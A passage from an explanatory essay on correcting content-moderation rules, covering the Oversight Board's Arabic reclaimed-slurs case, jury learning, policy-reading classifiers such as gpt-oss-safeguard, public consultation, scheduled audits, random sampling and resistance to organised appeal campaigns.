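The European Commission is now reviewing the system. An outside study it published in November 2026, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists five problem areas, including fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. On 4 December, the Commission invited public evidence on the whole DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

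Chatbots do not fit easily into this system. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but the dispute bodies serve users of online platforms who disagree with a moderation decision. If a chatbot tells someone that living apart from a spouse is unhealthy, there is no post to restore, so that person has no obvious place to appeal.

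### Five reviews of an Instagram post

Meta created the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions independently. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about rules do not. The board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) examined a November 2021 post by an Instagram account about queer Arab culture. The post showed Arabic insults for effeminate men. In the caption, the author said that people had used one of these words against them, that they did not condone such use, and that they wanted to reclaim the words' power.

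Meta's rules allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post.

| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A report for nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| **2** | A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| **3** | The author's appeal | Restored |
| **4** | A report for hate speech | Removed |
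| **5** | The author's second appeal | Stayed down |

Three of the five got it wrong, although the caption stated the author's purpose. Meta could not explain why, because its moderators did not record their reasons. It restored the post before the board took the case, but only because an employee noticed the removal and filled in an internal form. The board pointed out that employees are much less likely to notice posts in languages other than English or from groups with few members at Meta.

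Repeated reports make such mistakes more likely. The author said that homophobic trolls reported the account's posts in large numbers. If five moderators each review a report on the same post independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly removing it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. A platform could reduce this risk by requiring new evidence before it reopens a case already settled on appeal.

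The case did lead to wider changes. After the board selected it, Meta audited one of the words and took it off its general Arabic list of slurs, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. Meta also published an overview of how it compiles and checks these lists. But it refused to translate its internal guidance into Arabic. Meta argued in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* that all its reviewers were fluent in English and that translations would lag behind frequent updates.

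The board can also recommend rule changes, which affect many posts. It urged Meta to end its blanket ban on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", and to remove posts containing it only if they showed clear signs of violence or broke another rule, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's Oversight Board urges company to end ban on Arabic word "shaheed"*. Such a change can prevent mistakes that nobody would have appealed. But the board reviews very few cases and works slowly. It decided the case about the Arabic insults seven months after the post appeared, and a short-lived custom might have ended by then.

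### Who should label the examples?

The five reviews show that a person can know a language and still misunderstand how a minority uses it. The Oversight Board therefore urged Meta to consult the groups that slurs target, country by country. An AI company can also pay members of these groups to label training data. This would not always make a classifier more lenient, since LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a comment toxic in the survey by Kumar and colleagues.

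A few members cannot speak for a whole group, because people within a group evidently disagree a lot. When Kumar and colleagues fitted Perspective's threshold to each person, its accuracy improved by 86% on average, but fitting the threshold to a demographic group improved accuracy by only 22%.

Personal thresholds work well for deciding what each reader sees, but they don't help a platform decide whether to remove a post for everyone. A member of a pro-anorexia forum could also set one to let every dieting tip through.

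Jury learning, which researchers at Stanford University proposed in 2022, preserves disagreement among annotators. The usual method combines their answers into one label for each item and trains a classifier on those labels. In jury learning, the program learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The company using it chooses what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the program predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict.

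In the earlier example, 60% of outsiders marked a post about a living funeral as harmful, compared with 10% of people who had been to one. If the company reserves a quarter of the seats for people who know the custom, the expected share of votes for "harmful" is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, just under half.

Members of a group can also excuse harm that they cause or suffer. Suppose that 90% of outsiders but only 10% of a pro-anorexia forum's members consider its dieting tips harmful. If the forum's members held the same quarter of the seats, 70% of the expected votes would still be for "harmful". They would need more than half the seats to change the verdict.

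In these invented cases, reserving a limited number of seats protects the harmless custom without protecting the dangerous tips. But this works only because outsiders are divided about living funerals and nearly unanimous about the tips. Psychiatrists in 1960 were nearly unanimous that homosexuality was a disorder, so reserving a quarter of the seats would not have helped gay men. The company must also decide which group is relevant, and it could overlook the people most affected, as Berlin overlooked the boys in Helmut Kentler's project.

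Jury learning therefore makes the choice of judges visible and easy to change, but the company still has to make that choice.

### Classifiers that read the rule

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a written policy as input along with each text, as the classifier by Chakrabarti and colleagues does, so a developer can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects and for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier. A practice that is only a few months old typically meets both conditions.

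OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives their accuracy on three tests.

| Model | Every label right under several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat, questions to a chatbot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-safeguard, larger** | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller** | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| **Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model** | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
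| **GPT-5 Thinking** | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The results in the first column look worse than they are, and the F1 scores are more reassuring. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right label under every one. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five only 46–47% of the time.

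OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that this model is too slow and expensive to run on all the content of a large platform. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its own Safety Reasoner evaluates.

A company could use such a two-step system to correct many false positives but few false negatives. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 4,000 posts about living funerals and missed 1,000 harmful posts. If the slower model processed only flagged posts, adding one sentence to its policy might clear most of the 4,000, but the model would never receive the harmful posts that the classifier missed.

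The models also write out their reasoning, so a reviewer can look for the step that went wrong. Meta could not do this with its moderators' decisions on the Instagram post. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy the model is supposed to apply. A reviewer should therefore test an explanation by changing the relevant sentence in the policy and checking whether the verdict changes.

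Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, so researchers can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, which they won't be able to do with Perspective once Google closes it. OpenAI was still building on gpt-oss-safeguard in March 2026, when it published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

These models make a rule faster to change but do not help anyone notice that it needs changing. Their accuracy figures measure only agreement with labels that OpenAI considered correct.

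### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into rules a model can learn from.

Broad support is a poor test for an emerging norm, however, because most people do not yet accept the norm. If only 30% approve of couples living apart, a vote on whether a chatbot should treat this as healthy will probably fail. Companies may get a better answer by asking about a general principle, such as whether a chatbot should avoid criticising adults for an unusual arrangement that they freely chose and that hurts nobody. People can support that principle even if they would hate to live apart from their own partners.

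Open consultations have a different weakness in that few people may take part. The Oversight Board received only three public comments on the case about Arabic insults. It also spoke directly with organisations that work on LGBTQIA+ rights, and some participants warned that a reclaimed word may still sound like an insult to others, whatever the speaker intends. A majority vote would probably have missed this warning, which supports judging the use of a word in context rather than declaring the word harmless everywhere.

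### Reviewing categories on a schedule

A scheduled review forces a company to reconsider a rule even if nobody has complained. Meta audits its slur lists every year, and its regional and operational teams decide whether each word is still offensive enough to stay. To add a word, they must collect at least 50 posts that contain it, study how people use it locally, and get approval from several other teams.

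A random sample of 50 posts is enough to reveal a substantial friendly use of a word. If 30% of the posts containing the word use it without hostility, the sample should include about 15 of them. A team that searches only posts users have reported will find far fewer. The team also has to recognise friendly use. Meta tells reviewers to treat a slur as a violation unless the context shows that it is permitted, so a post may be counted as hostile if its author belongs to a small group and assumes that friends will understand the joke.

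Regular review does not guarantee a correction. The American Psychiatric Association kept homosexuality in the 1968 revision of its manual, despite Evelyn Hooker's study. Reviewers can confirm what they already believe. They are more likely to find a mistake if the company must produce new evidence of harm to keep a category, including evidence from people it has never flagged.

The company should also publish its criteria. The Oversight Board could not tell whether Meta had audited the Arabic word as part of its annual routine or because the board had taken the case. If the case prompted the audit, other mistaken entries may have stayed on the list because no case drew attention to them.

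### Milder actions than removal

A platform that is unsure about a post can add a warning, limit it to adults, show it to fewer people or offer a helpline number instead of removing it. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with blurred nipples. The centre recommended restoring the photograph for users over 18, and Meta did so in March 2026.

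Sometimes a platform's software can't remove only part of a post. Meta's moderators objected to individual pictures in the Arabic post, but Instagram's tools could only remove all the pictures at once. Meta had considered a tool for removing single images but had not made it a priority. The Oversight Board said that removing everything would have been disproportionate even if one image had broken the rules.

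Milder actions also preserve evidence that deletion would destroy, such as how friends respond to a post about a living funeral.

But users may not notice that a platform is showing their posts to fewer people, and they can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about such restrictions only in March 2026. Moderators may also use a mild penalty more freely because each mistake seems minor. Milder actions are inadequate for some harms, since a warning on a video of child abuse would leave the video in circulation.

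### Checking posts at random

Appeals cover only the cases that somebody chose to dispute. To find other errors, a platform can have people review a random sample of flagged posts for false positives and a random sample of unflagged posts for harm that the classifier missed.

The second task needs much larger samples. In the example of a million posts, 977,300 are unflagged and 1,000 of those are harmful, or about one in 977. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged posts at random would find about one harmful post on average, and would have to read about 2,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Platforms can save effort by sampling more of the posts that scored just below the threshold or that cover fast-growing subjects. They should still choose some posts at random, because a classifier may give a new kind of harm a very low score.

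Reviewers should judge posts without knowing whether the classifier flagged them, just as Hooker's experts rated men's adjustment without knowing which men were gay. Reviewers should also judge whether a post breaks the current rule separately from whether it seems likely to hurt anyone. If they often find posts that break the rule but seem unlikely to hurt anyone, the classifier may be working properly and the rule may be wrong. The rule may also be missing a new harm if they often find posts that seem likely to hurt someone but don't break it.

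Measuring accuracy across all posts together is not enough to detect these errors. The Oversight Board found that Meta regularly tested how accurately it enforced its hate speech rules, but did not separately measure whether it could tell hostile uses of slurs from reclaimed ones. A group or subject that accounts for 1% of posts would contribute about ten posts to a random sample of 1,000, too few for a reliable error rate. The platform would need a separate random sample of those posts.

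### Who else can use a fast correction?

Every mechanism that lets people correct a mistake about a harmless norm also gives organised groups a way to defend a harmful one. The paedophile networks around Kentler, for example, attached themselves to a justified campaign for gay rights. They would have been willing to send a platform hundreds of appeals, volunteer as annotators and answer public consultations.

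Organised complaints can also be right. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions in the disputes it reviewed from the three groups that campaign against hate and discrimination. These groups also use the results to show platforms and regulators where moderation repeatedly fails. A platform that ignored organised groups would lose this information, so platforms should judge each complaint on its evidence and give no weight to the number of complaints.

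Random samples are harder to manipulate than appeals. If a group writes 5,000 of a million posts and submits 5,000 appeals, it may account for most of the appeals, but its posts will still make up only about 0.5% of a random sample.

More frequent reviews correct mistakes sooner but give campaigners more chances to weaken justified bans. Suppose a company reviews such a ban once a year, and a group that wants to weaken it has a 2% chance of persuading the reviewers. With monthly reviews and the same chance each time, the group would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. If the company required two successive monthly reviews to agree, that chance would fall to about 0.4%, while a mistaken ban on a harmless practice would last only one extra month. These figures assume that the reviews are independent, but a campaign that has misled one panel may well mislead the next,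 so the second panel should have different members and collect its own evidence.

How quickly a company should relax a rule also depends on the harm a mistake could do. If it stops flagging living funerals and later finds that it has missed people in danger, some of them may already have died. It would therefore be sensible to soon stop deleting the posts but keep showing the helpline number for longer. For a practice involving children or dependent adults, a company should not relax a rule until someone independent has spoken privately with those who have the least power to refuse.

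Companies can tighten or abandon protections just as quickly. Meta needed only one announcement in January 2025 to let users call gay people mentally ill. A requirement to publish the evidence and wait for comments would have slowed that change too.
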